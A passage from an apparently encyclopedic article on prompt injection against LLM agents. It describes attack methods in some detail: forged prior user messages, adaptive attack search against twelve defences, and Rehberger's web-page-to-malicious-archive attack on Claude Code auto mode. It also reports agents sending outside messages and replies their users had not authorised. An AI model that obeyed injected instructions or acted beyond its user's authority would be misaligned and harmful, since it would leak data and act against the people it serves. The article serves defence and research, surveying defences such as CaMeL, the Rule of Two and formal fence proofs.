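If all three hold, there are two possible situations, one honest and one fraudulent, in which the agent has exactly the same information. Whatever rule it follows, it must therefore pay with the same probability in both. Call that probability *p*. The agent wrongly pays the fraudster with probability *p* and wrongly refuses the honest employee with probability 1 − *p*, and

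*p* + (1 − *p*) = 1.

An agent that pays 30% of such requests pays 30% of the fraudulent ones and refuses 70% of the honest ones. Whatever share it pays, at least one of the two error rates is 50% or more. An agent that follows a fixed rule, such as always paying or always refusing, is certain to be wrong in one of the two situations.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian add that an attacker may not need to fake an approval. An email might ask the agent to confirm a meeting because an important client has been waiting since Monday and the company could lose the account. Confirming the meeting helps the user if the story is true, but if the attacker made it up, the agent would be acting on a false reason that would have been a good one if true.

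The mathematics is simple and correct. The problem resembles the conflict between checking a vote and keeping it secret, because users want an agent to act on true claims and ignore false ones that look identical. How often the second and third premises hold remains open. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian say their theorem doesn't prove that such a pair of situations exists in every deployment, though they expect such pairs to become more common as agents gain independence.

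### Human assistants face the same limit

The proof doesn't mention language models. A human secretary who received the refund email and couldn't reach the department head would face the same two situations. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) similarly compares agents to staff who give refunds. A company expects customers to sometimes deceive these staff, so it limits how much each employee can refund. OpenAI thinks agents need similar limits because spotting a well-written injection has become as hard as spotting a lie.

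This objection to the impossibility argument succeeds. Companies employ people whom strangers can deceive, so the argument alone can't show that nobody should employ an agent. But the objection doesn't show that agents are as safe as people. In the experiments on role confusion, models did something close to mistaking a sentence in a letter for their own thoughts, which a secretary wouldn't do. Willison also points out that he would let a trusted friend use his browser partly because the friend would face social consequences for abusing that trust, while an AI system faces none.

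Attackers can also practise on a copy of the model before they contact anyone, which a swindler can't do with a human secretary. They can then send the same message to everyone who uses that model. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian found that emails they had refined against one model often worked unchanged on models from other companies.

Some of the recorded mistakes were not caused by missing information. In one test, a colleague's email asked the agent to do an internal task, which the user had authorised, and to send a message to an outside company, which the user had not. No attacker was involved. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 sent the outside message in 65% of the scenarios, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6%. When the user stated plainly that outside messages needed approval, GPT-5.2 still sent 12% of them and Claude sent none. The theorem doesn't cover errors of this kind, and these differences suggest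 that better training and clearer instructions can prevent many of them.

### Checking the claims

The second premise fails if the agent can find out whether a claim is true. It could look up the approval in the company's records, ask the user, or require a cryptographic signature from the department head. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian accept that their theorem no longer applies once a trusted check distinguishes the two situations, but they argue that attackers can invent endless kinds of claims and each check covers only some of them. For example, a signature proves who sent a message, but not whether a client is about to leave.

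In their own main experiment, an attacking model kept rewriting emails until an email assistant sent a reply that its user hadn't authorised, and it succeeded in 96.7% of cases. Its most common trick was to forge an earlier message from the user and quote it below the new one. The assistant had recognised a cruder version of the claim as prompt injection, but it described the forged message as something the user had "explicitly stated". It had no tool for searching the user's sent mail, where the forged message would normally have been missing, and its instructions told it not to ask the user before sending. The assistant's model was capable and still believed the forgery, but a better-equipped assistant might have exposed it, so the experiment isn't an example of a claim that nobody could check.

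How far the argument applies depends on the agent's job. An agent that refunds late deliveries can check each complaint against the courier's records, and may never have to rely on a customer's word. A general assistant that handles all of somebody's email will get claims it can't verify every day. It can ask the user about each one, but the user wanted an assistant so that they wouldn't have to read the email themselves.

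Designers can also stop untrusted content from influencing the agent's choice of actions, as a system called CaMeL does. Willison considers this approach credible. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian object that an agent isolated this way would ignore the department head's approval even when it was real. Some owners would gladly accept that loss of usefulness.

### Does it rule out only perfection?

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian write that their argument "does not mean defenses are futile". Like Cohen's proof about virus detectors, it shows that some errors are unavoidable, but not how many.

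Errors do more harm here, however. Nobody needed Cohen's contrived program, but the company in the refund example wants to pay honest requests, which look exactly like fraudulent ones. Suppose an agent receives 1,000 requests for $400 each, all citing an approval it can't check, and 10 are fraudulent. Paying them all loses $4,000, while refusing them all turns away 990 honest employees. Most companies would probably pay and audit the claims later, but fraud would increase once people learned that the agent always paid.

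Attackers' persistence is also why Willison wrote that in security a solution that works 99% of the time "is no good". If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker who sent one person 100 different emails would succeed at least once with probability

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63.

That would be intolerable for an agent that can empty a bank account, but it might be acceptable for one that can only label emails, because the user can undo the damage. By June 2026 Willison believed the AI companies' training was making attacks much harder, but he still advised against any production system in which a successful injection "could cause irreversible damage".

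## How often attacks on LLM agents succeed

Published success rates for attacks on LLM agents range from 0% to nearly 100%. Much of the spread comes from how researchers choose the attacks. Rates are usually low when tests reuse known attacks and much higher when attackers can learn from their failures.

### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

Nasr and colleagues, who bypassed 12 published defences in 2025, automated much of this learning. In one of their methods, a language model proposed malicious texts, the researchers ran them against the defended system and scored the results, and the model rewrote the most promising ones. The team allowed itself plenty of computing power because it wanted to know whether anyone could break each defence, not how efficiently.

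The defences relied on four main ideas:

| Idea | Example | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Add instructions to the prompt | Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Over 95% |
| Train the model on known attacks | Meta SecAlign | 96% |
| Scan the text with a separate detector | PIGuard | 71% |
| Use a check the attacker doesn't know about | MELON runs the agent twice, on different requests, and compares its actions | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows how it works |

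In earlier testing, Meta SecAlign let through only 2% of a fixed set of attacks. PIGuard resisted attacks best of the 12 defences. Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors useful as one layer of defence because they stop some unsophisticated attackers.

More than 500 people also attacked some of the defences in an online competition, which had a $20,000 prize fund according to Willison. They broke every scenario they faced, while automated search succeeded in 69% of a subset that both attempted. The human result shows only that at least one person beat each scenario, not that a typical attacker would.

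*The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 78 papers. Researchers still tested defences mainly against handwritten templates, although 14 of the 37 papers on attacks used automated search. The team also tried eight defences on tasks that require the agent to act on what it reads, such as a configuration file. None combined strong security, usefulness and speed. Many had looked effective in earlier tests because they made the agent ignore such material.

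Nasr and colleagues mostly studied protections that other people had added to existing models, so their results are weaker evidence about newer models, which AI companies have trained more heavily to resist injection.

### Six thousand emails to one assistant

In February 2026 Fernando Irarrázaval gave an AI agent an email address and invited strangers to make it leak a secret file. The agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with about 15 lines of security instructions. Irarrázaval (2026) reported in *What happens when you put an AI agent's email on Hacker News* that the agent received 4,000 emails from 1,600 senders in three days and leaked nothing. The total later reached about 6,000 attempts, and the secret still had not leaked when Willison (2026) wrote about the challenge in June.

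This is progress since 2022, when a one-line prank could redirect GPT-3. But the challenge favoured the defender. Irarrázaval had announced it on the forum Hacker News as cuchoi (2026), and a reader there predicted that the agent would win because it would see many attempts at once, and the clumsy ones would make the subtle ones more obvious. Something like this happened around the 500th email, when the agent wrote in its memory that it was probably facing a coordinated security exercise. It also began skipping emails that looked like attacks, and Irarrázaval had to restart it several times.

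Most senders made one-shot attempts. Irarrázaval thinks a patient attacker who exchanged 20 messages with the agent would be more dangerous than someone who sent 20 variations at once. The agent also had an unusually easy rule to follow. No honest email required it to reveal the file, so it could refuse every such request, whereas an assistant that handles refunds or meetings has to grant the legitimate ones.

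### Auto mode and human reviewers

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, can ask the user for permission before it acts. In "auto mode", a classifier instead reviews the agent's actions and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's systems. A separate check scans web pages and files for injected instructions and warns the agent about them.

On 14 August 2026 Anthropic began making auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. In October it announced that auto mode would also become the default in most of its other Claude apps. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes the tests behind the decision.

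One test compared the classifier with people. A research company had 1,053 paid testers work through a coding session and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Testers refused 143 of these commands (13.6%), and auto mode blocked 937 (89%), including 800 that the tester had approved. Testers refused 6 that auto mode would have allowed, so 110 (1,053 − 937 − 6) would have got past both.

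Testers also became less careful as they worked. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. Ordinary users of Claude Code approve 97% of the requests they see, although most of those are probably harmless.

This is good evidence that asking people to approve every command protects them poorly. The gap may be smaller in real work, because the testers were not risking their own files. The 89% also comes from commands that were obviously dangerous. The classifier missed 12% of the attacks that the safety company Apollo Research designed to get past it, and 7% after Anthropic improved it. *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes a harder test of an earlier version, with 128 scenarios in which it was unclear what the user had permitted. The test involved no attacker, and auto mode missed 81% of the actions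 in which the agent itself went too far.

### No successes in 720 attempts

Anthropic also hired a company called Trajectory Labs to test prompt injection. The company prepared 72 scenarios in which a successful attack could cause irreversible harm, such as fraud or the theft of private data, and ran each one ten times. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. Attacks succeeded in 42 of 720 attempts (5.83%) against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which used a similar review feature in OpenAI's own programming agent. OpenAI released a new version of that feature shortly before Anthropic published the comparison.

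Much of the resistance to these attacks comes from the Claude models themselves. With auto mode and other safeguards off, attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average. That would be two successes in 2,160 attempts if the average covers the same three models, which is too few to show how much protection auto mode added.

The system card that Anthropic published with Opus 5, a report on the model's capabilities and safety, also covers prompt injection. Willison reported in July that Boris Cherny of Anthropic summarised the results by calling Opus 5 "our least prompt injectable model yet".

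A result of zero still leaves room for a true rate above zero. Suppose that each attempt has the same chance *p* of success and that the attempts are independent. The chance that all 720 fail is (1 − *p*)⁷²⁰. The largest *p* for which this chance is at least 5% comes from

(1 − *p*)⁷²⁰ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 0.0042.

At 95% confidence, the result is therefore compatible with any success rate up to about 0.42%. An attacker who can send emails automatically could make a million attempts, and at a rate of 0.42%, about 4,200 of them would succeed.

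The attempts were not fully independent either, because each scenario ran ten times. If all ten runs of a scenario ended the same way, the test would have only 72 separate results, and the limit would rise to about 4.1%. The correct limit is probably between these two.

More importantly, both limits apply only to attacks like those in the test. Trajectory Labs had refined its attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7. The attacks were new to the newer models, which made the test fairer than one that reused famous examples. But nobody had adjusted them to beat the newer models or auto mode, so they were not adaptive attacks on the system Anthropic was releasing. Willison wrote on 8 August that he would love to believe Anthropic had solved the problem but wanted more independent confirmation.

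### Rehberger's attack on auto mode

In *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, published on 26 August, the security researcher Johann Rehberger (wunderwuzzi, 2026) describes an attack that starts when a user asks Claude Code to summarise a website. The site's response leads the agent to download an archive and run harmless-looking code, which loads a malicious file from the archive. Rehberger reported that the attack ran his code in 60% to 80% of attempts.

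Rehberger's samples were very small. Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* reports that the main attack succeeded in three of five runs, and two versions of a variant succeeded in three of five and four of five. For four successes in five runs, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate is about 28% to 99%. But even 28% is far above the 0.42% in Anthropic's test, so luck can't explain the difference. Rehberger had designed an attack for this system, and the 72 scenarios evidently contained nothing that worked as well. Cornelißen (2026), in *0,00 Prozent im Test, 80 Prozent im Angriff*, concludes that both figures are correct.

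In a few runs, Claude noticed the malware and tried to shut it down, but auto mode blocked the command. Anthropic responded that the behaviour was "working as designed", according to *Claude Code can be hijacked by a web page* (Constantin, 2026).

People also disputed whether the attack was prompt injection. In a Hacker News thread about *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, one commenter called it a trojan aimed at Claude, because it never turned the agent malicious. Willison changed his description after a reader on another forum pointed out that Claude had not followed any malicious instruction from the website. He now calls it a "confused environment attack", in which the agent's surroundings mislead it.

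If prompt injection means getting a model to obey planted instructions, the critics are right, and the attack doesn't contradict Anthropic's figure. If it means any content that makes a model act against its user's wishes, the attack counts as prompt injection. Under both definitions, the user ends up with an attacker's program on the computer. On 8 August, Willison had described a similar possible attack, in which a malicious software package's instructions for running its tests tell the agent to fetch another malicious package. He didn't see how any version of auto mode could stop it.

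### Attacks that resemble the task

Attackers can also ask for something that looks like part of the agent's job. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian used this approach to get an email assistant running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 to send unauthorised replies in 96.7% of cases. Ordinary emails with no special preparation succeeded in only 0.67% of cases, or one scenario in 150.

The attacking model knew the assistant's instructions and could make up to 45 attempts per scenario, in three separate series of 15. Its first email worked 61% of the time. The best emails, sent unchanged to other models, worked 92.6% of the time on Google's Gemini 3 Pro, 89.3% on OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and 63.3% on the newer GPT-5.4.

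When the researchers told the attacker to use only persuasion and no forged messages, it rarely succeeded against Claude. It succeeded against GPT-5.2 in 79% of cases, although it sometimes broke the rule by claiming that the user had agreed.

Detectors did little to help. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested two versions of a detector called Prompt Guard on pairs of emails that differed in one clause. One email in each pair claimed authority the user hadn't granted, and the other had a neutral remark in its place. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the detectors scored 0.43 and 0.59. They look for typical attack phrases, but these emails read like normal office correspondence.

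The 96.7% figure is compatible with the 720 failures. Sonnet 4.6 is an older model and was working without auto mode, and an unauthorised reply is usually much less harmful than fraud. An agent may also be more likely to send an ordinary reply than to do something obviously alarming.

In *On Task, Off Track* (October 2026), Gong, Wang and colleagues examined that possibility with newer models. They built attacks whose goals stayed close to the user's request. In one example, the user asks a banking agent to set up a recurring payment of 50. A conventional attack tells the agent to change the user's password, while the new attacks tell it to start the payment a day late or to pay 51.

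The researchers wrote all the attacks in advance and used the same ones on every model. The table shows how often at least one of three attempts worked on AgentDojo, a standard set of simulated tasks for agents:

| Model | Unrelated goal | Incorrect version of the task | Harmful version of the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.5% | 7.5% | 2.8% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 1.5% | 10.9% | 4.1% |
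| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.3% | 32.4% | 5.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 5.9% | 32.2% | 8.3% |

All seven models in the study did worse when the attacker's goal resembled the real task. A model's resistance to conventional attacks is therefore a poor guide to its resistance to subtler ones. Many of the incorrect results would do little damage, and harmful results were much less common. The models might do better in normal use, because Gong and colleagues turned off GPT-5.6 Sol's step-by-step reasoning, set Claude's to low, and added no other defences.

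### When more training attacks gave a weaker defence

Developers often strengthen a model by collecting successful attacks and training the model to resist them. In November 2026, researchers in Canada, China and Sweden reported that a bigger collection can produce a weaker defence. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) describes how they ran two automated attack tools against the same small model. One tool found 7,132 working attacks and the other 4,282. The researchers trained a copy of the model on each collection and tested both copies with unfamiliar attacks.

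At its worst, the copy trained on the larger collection failed in 19 of 40 tasks, while the other copy failed in 11. Chance could explain much of that gap, since there were only 40 tasks, but the larger collection also gave the weaker defence in two of the three other comparisons. The researchers attribute this to the attack tool, which keeps rewording a trick once it succeeds. Thousands of attacks may therefore teach the model to recognise only a few tricks.

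A system called PIPETTE rewards an attack tool for finding new techniques and trains the agent to check before each action whether the action serves the user's request. After this training, standard attacks on the AgentDojo benchmark succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on average. Attackers who rewrote their texts over around 250 tries still succeeded on up to 10% of 40 tasks. The researchers had chosen these tasks because simple attacks had worked on them before the training.

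## Agent designs that limit what an attacker can gain

Training makes attacks on LLM agents succeed less often but has not stopped them entirely. Some designers therefore assume that an attacker will eventually fool the model, and they limit what a fooled model can do. Chrome's developers assumed the same of the part of the browser that reads web pages.

### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

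Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warned against giving one agent all three of these:

- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content
- a way to send data out

His example is an email claiming that Simon wants his password-reset messages forwarded to the sender and then deleted. This attack can work on an agent that manages an inbox because the inbox holds the reset messages, anyone can send mail to it, and the agent can forward mail. If the agent could not send anything out, it might still try to obey, but the attacker would not receive the messages.

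Besides email, an attacker can send data out in the address of an image, as Bargury's attack on ChatGPT did, or in the address of a web page. Willison listed 17 products and features in which researchers had found such attacks since April 2023. The companies fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the route the data took. They can't do that for a user who combines tools from different companies, such as one that reads private files, one that fetches web pages and one that posts messages.

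The trifecta covers only theft, but a fooled agent can also delete files or make payments. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), which builds on the trifecta and on Chrome's Rule of 2, covers these harms as well. Until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, it allows an agent no more than two of these properties in one session:

- **A:** it processes untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
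- **C:** it can change things or communicate with the outside world.

Meta's example is an assistant called Email-Bot. A spam email tells it to collect the contents of the user's inbox and send them to the attacker. Giving up any one of the properties stops the theft:

| Property given up | What Email-Bot does instead | Why the theft fails |
|---|---|---|
| A | Reads email only from trusted senders | The spam never reaches the model |
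| B | Works in a test system without real data | There is nothing worth stealing |
| C | Writes only to trusted recipients, or after a person has checked the draft | The inbox never reaches the attacker |

An agent that needs all three must have supervision, such as a person who approves its actions. Meta warns that users may confirm requests blindly, and most of the paid testers of Claude Code approved a dangerous command.

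Meta's original diagram labelled every pair of properties "safe". Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, liked the rule but objected to that label for agents with A and C, because an agent that reads untrusted content and can change things may do harm even without access to private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that B covers all sensitive systems, so an agent without B can change only things that don't matter, such as files in a sandbox. Meta still changed the label to "lower risk". Ayzenberg's reading is consistent, but it makes the rule stricter than it first appears, because most useful agents change something that matters.

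### Lockdown Mode

OpenAI's Lockdown Mode restricts the ways data can leave ChatGPT. OpenAI offered it to organisations in February 2026 (*Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT*, 2026) and began extending it to personal accounts in June.

Suppose a user uploads a file containing a hidden instruction for ChatGPT to open attacker.com/?d= followed by the user's salary. Normally, the request would deliver the salary to the attacker's server. In Lockdown Mode, ChatGPT can browse only copies of web pages that OpenAI has already stored, so no request leaves the company's network, however persuasive the hidden instruction is. Willison (2026) approved of the setting because ordinary software enforces the limits, not an AI system that an attacker could mislead. He added that its existence implies that ChatGPT's default settings don't robustly protect data from a determined attacker.

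Users give up features for this protection. According to OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, the setting disables ChatGPT's agent mode and deep research tool, and stops ChatGPT from downloading files or fetching images. An injected instruction can still cause a wrong answer, and data may still leak through apps that an organisation leaves connected. The setting also does not affect network access in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent.

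### Two models, only one of which reads the email

People who want an agent to read private files and also act on them need a different design. In 2023 Willison proposed splitting the agent into a privileged model, which chooses the actions, and a quarantined model, which reads untrusted text but has no tools. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, give the example of a user who wants a summary of some meeting notes sent to an employee. If the employee is called Priya, the agent works like this:

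1. The privileged model reads the user's request and nothing else. It decides to find the notes, have them summarised and email the summary to Priya.
2. Ordinary software fetches the notes and stores them under a label. The privileged model can refer to the label but can't see the text.
3. The quarantined model reads the notes and writes the summary.
4. The software sends the summary to Priya without showing it to the privileged model.

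If the notes contain a hidden command to email the payroll file to a stranger, the quarantined model may try to obey, but it has no tool for sending email. It can still write a false summary, which Priya will receive.

CaMeL, a system that researchers published in 2025, develops this design further. Its privileged model writes the whole plan in advance as a short program:

```
notes = find_file("Monday meeting")
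summary = quarantined_model("Summarise this", notes)
send_email("Priya", summary)
```

An interpreter then runs the program and tracks where each value came from. It records, for example, that the summary came from the notes and that only certain people may read them. Before each tool call, it checks the call against a policy. If the policy lets private text go only to people already allowed to read the source, the interpreter blocks the email unless Priya is one of them.

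The policy matters because an attacker can sometimes do harm without changing the plan. If the plan takes the recipient's address from the notes, anyone who can edit the notes can insert another address. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) examines the general problem that a fixed plan doesn't stop false data that fits the plan.

### What CaMeL costs

Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL on AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks in which one agent delegates work to four others. CaMeL reduced the share of tasks completed by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, and by an average of 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared CaMeL with nine other defences. CaMeL gave the best protection overall, but it also reduced task completion the most on four of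 the five models tested.

CaMeL clearly protected agents on a second set of tasks, which Peters-Gill and colleagues adapted from AgentDojo. Attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL and 0.2% with it. Nearly all of that improvement came from two older models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, where attacks on unprotected agents succeeded 36.1% and 24.6% of the time. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without CaMeL, but the researchers point out that the attacks may not have been strong enough. CaMeL doesn't need to recognise an attack, so an attacker gains nothing by rewording it, provided that somebody has written the policies correctly.

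Most of the lost tasks failed because the model had to commit to a plan too early. An ordinary agent can add a step after seeing a tool's result, while CaMeL can follow only the steps it already planned.

This affects some requests much more than others. "Pay the bill in this file" leaves only the amount and the payee open, so the model can plan the payment without seeing the file. It can't plan "do all the tasks on my to-do list at this address" in advance, because the web page determines the steps. These requests are also the most dangerous for unprotected agents. Ma and colleagues found that a standard attack on GPT-4o-mini without a defence succeeded 87.5% of the time when the user left the action open, and between 43% and 64% of the time on more precise requests.

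### When one agent instructs another

The few attacks that got past CaMeL all exploited a weakness that arises when agents give each other work. Peters-Gill and colleagues demonstrated it with three agents, each protected by CaMeL. A user asked the main agent to send Julie a Slack message summarizing some job applications. The database of applications contained a planted instruction to email the data to an outside address.

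The main agent and the agent that read the database both treated the database's contents as untrusted. But the main agent then pasted the summary into its request to a third agent, which sent messages. The third agent treated everything in that request as coming from its user, so its privileged model read the planted instruction and wrote a plan with an extra step that emailed the applicants' details to the attacker.

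The researchers' fix sends requests and data separately. The main agent asks the third agent to "send the provided content" and passes the summary as a labelled value, which the privileged model can't read. The interpreter rejects any request that includes text from a tool. With this fix, none of the 949 attacks succeeded on any of the five models, and the share of tasks completed on AssetOpsBench fell by a further 3.2 points on average. A system of protected agents is itself protected only if the connections between them track which text is untrusted.

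### Comparing an agent with one that never obeys

Testing an agent against attacks cannot prove that it will resist the next one. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) instead proves what some designs guarantee against a worst-case model. Dongol produced the proofs, which run to about 31,600 lines, with help from Claude Code and verified them with Isabelle, a program that checks mathematical arguments step by step.

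The proofs concern agents that plan before they act. A trusted planner fixes the steps before the agent reads anything untrusted. A monitor, which is ordinary software, then allows or blocks each tool call.

A proof also needs an exact definition of "secure". One classical definition requires that nothing the attacker receives depends on the user's private data. That is too strict for many agents. Suppose Alice wants an assistant that answers meeting requests with the times she is free. An attacker could request a meeting, and the reply would depend on her private calendar, so the assistant would fail the definition even when it works as she intended.

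Dongol instead compares the agent with an imaginary reference agent that has the same plan and monitor, but whose model never follows instructions in untrusted content. The real agent is "relatively secure" if every leak it has also exists in the reference agent.

Suppose a private value could be either *s*₁ or *s*₂. The agent leaks the difference if some email makes it send the attacker one thing when the value is *s*₁ and another when it is *s*₂. The agent is relatively secure if, for every pair of values whose difference it leaks, some email, not necessarily the same one, would make the reference agent leak that difference too. Researchers first used this kind of comparison for flaws like Spectre, comparing a processor that runs instructions ahead of time with one that runs them in order.

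An email that tells Alice's assistant to send her calendar therefore causes no new leak, because a polite request for a meeting would have revealed the same information. If the email also tells it to include her password-reset code and it does, the assistant fails the test, because no email would make the reference agent send the code.

The definition can be too lenient. Suppose an agent's job is to tell callers whether they have guessed a four-digit PIN, and an injected instruction makes it send the PIN itself. The agent still passes, because an attacker could already have distinguished any two PINs by guessing one of them, but a single message now replaces up to 9,999 guesses. The agent fails a stricter definition that Dongol also gives, in which the email to the reference agent must not depend on the secret.

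### An email summariser with and without a fence

In Dongol's main example, Alice asks her agent to summarise an email. The plan has three steps:

1. Look up Alice's private account number.
2. Read the email.
3. Write a summary and show it to Alice.

The agent also has a tool for fetching web pages, which the plan doesn't use. The attacker's email contains an instruction to fetch attacker.com/?d= followed by the account number, and the model follows it after step 2. The request reveals the account number to the attacker's server. The reference agent fetches nothing, whatever the email contains, so it does not have this leak, and the agent is therefore not relatively secure.

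The solution is a "fence", which means that the monitor withdraws the tool for fetching pages as soon as the agent reads the email. The model still tries to fetch the attacker's page, but the monitor blocks the request and the attacker's server receives nothing. This makes the agent relatively secure, even though the email fooled the model completely.

The monitor has to withdraw the tools no later than the agent's first untrusted read. If the agent reads an untrusted email and then a secret, and the monitor withdraws the tools only after that, an injected call can send the secret out first.

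The fence theorem extends this result from one summariser to every plan, and to every way in which a model might mistake text for an instruction. It guarantees relative security under these conditions:

- At the first untrusted read, the monitor withdraws every tool that an injected instruction could call, and never gives any of them back.
- Each injected instruction causes a single tool call, not a whole program.
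- The model obeys on a schedule fixed in advance, which can't depend on private data or on the monitor's answers.
- The attacker sees the contents and order of the agent's messages, but not their timing or the monitor's refusals.
- The agent eventually finishes. For an agent that may run for ever, the theorem also requires that the model can't go on obeying injected instructions without end.

The fence also meets the stricter definition. Until the agent first reads untrusted data, the model has no injected instruction to follow. After that, the monitor refuses every call that an injection can cause. A refused call sends nothing, so the refused calls can be deleted from the record of the agent's actions without changing the messages sent. The reference agent could have taken the remaining actions and sent exactly the same messages.

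Real models may break the condition about the schedule, because private data in the prompt can influence whether a model follows an instruction. The fence would probably still work, because a refused call sends nothing no matter when the model makes it, but Dongol leaves that case to future work.

The monitor must also control every channel through which data can leave. If the window showing Alice her summary loads images from the web, an injected instruction could put her account number in an image's address, and withdrawing the fetch tool would not stop the window from sending it. The guarantee depends on how completely the model describes the system, as it did with seL4, whose proof left out something that real processors did.

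### The price of a fence

The summariser can still do its job, because its plan never fetches a page. But an agent that has to answer an email after reading it couldn't reply if the monitor withdrew the sending tool. Relative security doesn't measure this loss, because the reference agent has the same monitor and can't reply either. Even a monitor that refuses every call passes the test, so developers have to check separately that a secure agent still does its job.

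Human approval can sometimes replace the fence. If Alice reads each reply and then permits the agent to send one email, an injected call can use that permission first to send her private data, and the monitor then blocks the reply she wanted. If she approves the exact message instead, the agent can send nothing else. Dongol proves that this is secure as long as the attacker can't observe timing and the model doesn't keep obeying injected instructions forever. The proof takes Alice's approval as given, so she isn't protected if she approves messages without reading them.

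Dongol also examined simplified versions of the two-model design. The design leaks if it doesn't record where values came from, because the quarantined model can copy the user's private notes into an answer that the plan sends to the attacker. A check like CaMeL's stops this, but in Dongol's example it also blocks the legitimate reply, which contains private data too.

The check can also miss a smaller leak. Suppose the plan sends the attacker a 1 if the quarantined model answers yes and a 0 if it answers no. Neither digit is private, so the check allows both. But the attacker can use an email to instruct the quarantined model to answer yes only if the notes mention a salary above $100,000, so the digit reveals whether they do. CaMeL has a strict mode designed to prevent this, but Dongol has not yet analysed it.

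### Approvals that arrive by email

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian object that an isolated agent would ignore even a genuine approval, and CaMeL's way of planning shows why this objection is hard to answer. The planner could write "if the email says the department head approved, pay", but a forged approval would then work unless the plan also checked the company's records. The forgery wouldn't break CaMeL's guarantee, because the attacker would only be choosing between steps already in the plan.

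Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian add that agents increasingly rely on content meant to instruct them, such as files describing new skills. An agent told to follow an installation guide has to act on the instructions in it.

### Which agents can have guarantees

Developers can already give useful guarantees for agents whose steps follow from the user's request, such as one that summarises an inbox or files incoming invoices in a fixed folder. The planner must see only trusted text, and the monitor must control every channel through which data can leave. An attacker then can't add a step or, if the monitor's rules are right, steal private data, but can still make the summary false.

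Programming agents and browser agents usually decide what to do next from what they have just read. Dongol's proofs don't cover an agent whose model chooses every call, because without a plan there is no reference agent to compare it with. They also don't cover teams of agents, injections that do damage without revealing anything, or tools whose answers depend on the request, such as a search engine run by the attacker.

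The firmest limits on these agents come from the environment they run in. Willison, agreeing with Rehberger, advises running unattended programming agents in a container or virtual machine, restricting their network access, and keeping passwords and keys out of reach. An attacker can't use an agent to steal passwords it can't reach, whatever the model does. But the program the agent writes eventually has to leave the container, and somebody has to decide whether it is safe to run.

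Nobody can yet give a comparable guarantee for a general assistant that reads strangers' emails, knows its user's private business and replies without asking for approval. Meta concedes that its rule doesn't suit some of the uses people most want, particularly background tasks, where asking for approval would interrupt the user or achieve little.

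## How LLM agents were deployed despite the warnings

Companies sold agents that read strangers' messages and act for their users without a guarantee that they were secure. In October 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT Atlas, a web browser with a built-in agent that can click, type and use the accounts its user is logged in to. OpenAI wrote in its announcement that its safeguards "don't eliminate every risk". Willison wrote on launch day that the risks of browser agents still felt "insurmountably high".

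Researchers soon showed that a few words hidden in a Google Doc could manipulate the Atlas agent, as Fortune (2025) reported. Brave, which makes a competing browser, warned that all AI browsers were vulnerable to such attacks.

### From Atlas to Gemini Spark

More agents followed in January 2026. Anthropic launched Claude Cowork, an agent for office work, for customers paying at least $100 a month, and within days extended it to those paying $20. Google began previewing "auto browse" for paying subscribers in the United States. The feature lets Google's Gemini model carry out tasks in Chrome and, according to jetstream.blog, asks for confirmation before steps such as posting on social media.

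Meanwhile, the programmer Peter Steinberger had released OpenClaw, a free LLM agent that people run on their own computers and connect to their email, files and messaging apps. Willison reported that more than 114,000 people had starred it on the code-sharing site GitHub when it was two months old. Stars measure interest more than use, but that is a lot of interest for a program that is hard to install. OpenAI hired Steinberger in February, and a foundation took over the project.

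Mithun MK (2026), in *Your AI agent will run your errands*, describes an IT consultant in Bengaluru who uses OpenClaw to summarise his Gmail and vacuum rooms of his home on request. It will soon also remind him to eat groceries before they expire. By May 2026, users of a similar free program, Hermes Agent, had documented 276 uses.

Google announced its own personal assistant, Gemini Spark, that month. Spark works with Gmail, Calendar, Drive and other Google services, and can run tasks on a schedule. In late July Google offered it to subscribers in more than 160 additional countries. It also began letting American users give Spark access to their logged-in accounts and saved passwords, as Coimbra and Dsilva (2026) announced in *Gemini Spark now integrates with Chrome*. Spark hands the task back to the user for sensitive steps such as payments.

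### What OpenAI and Google left to their users

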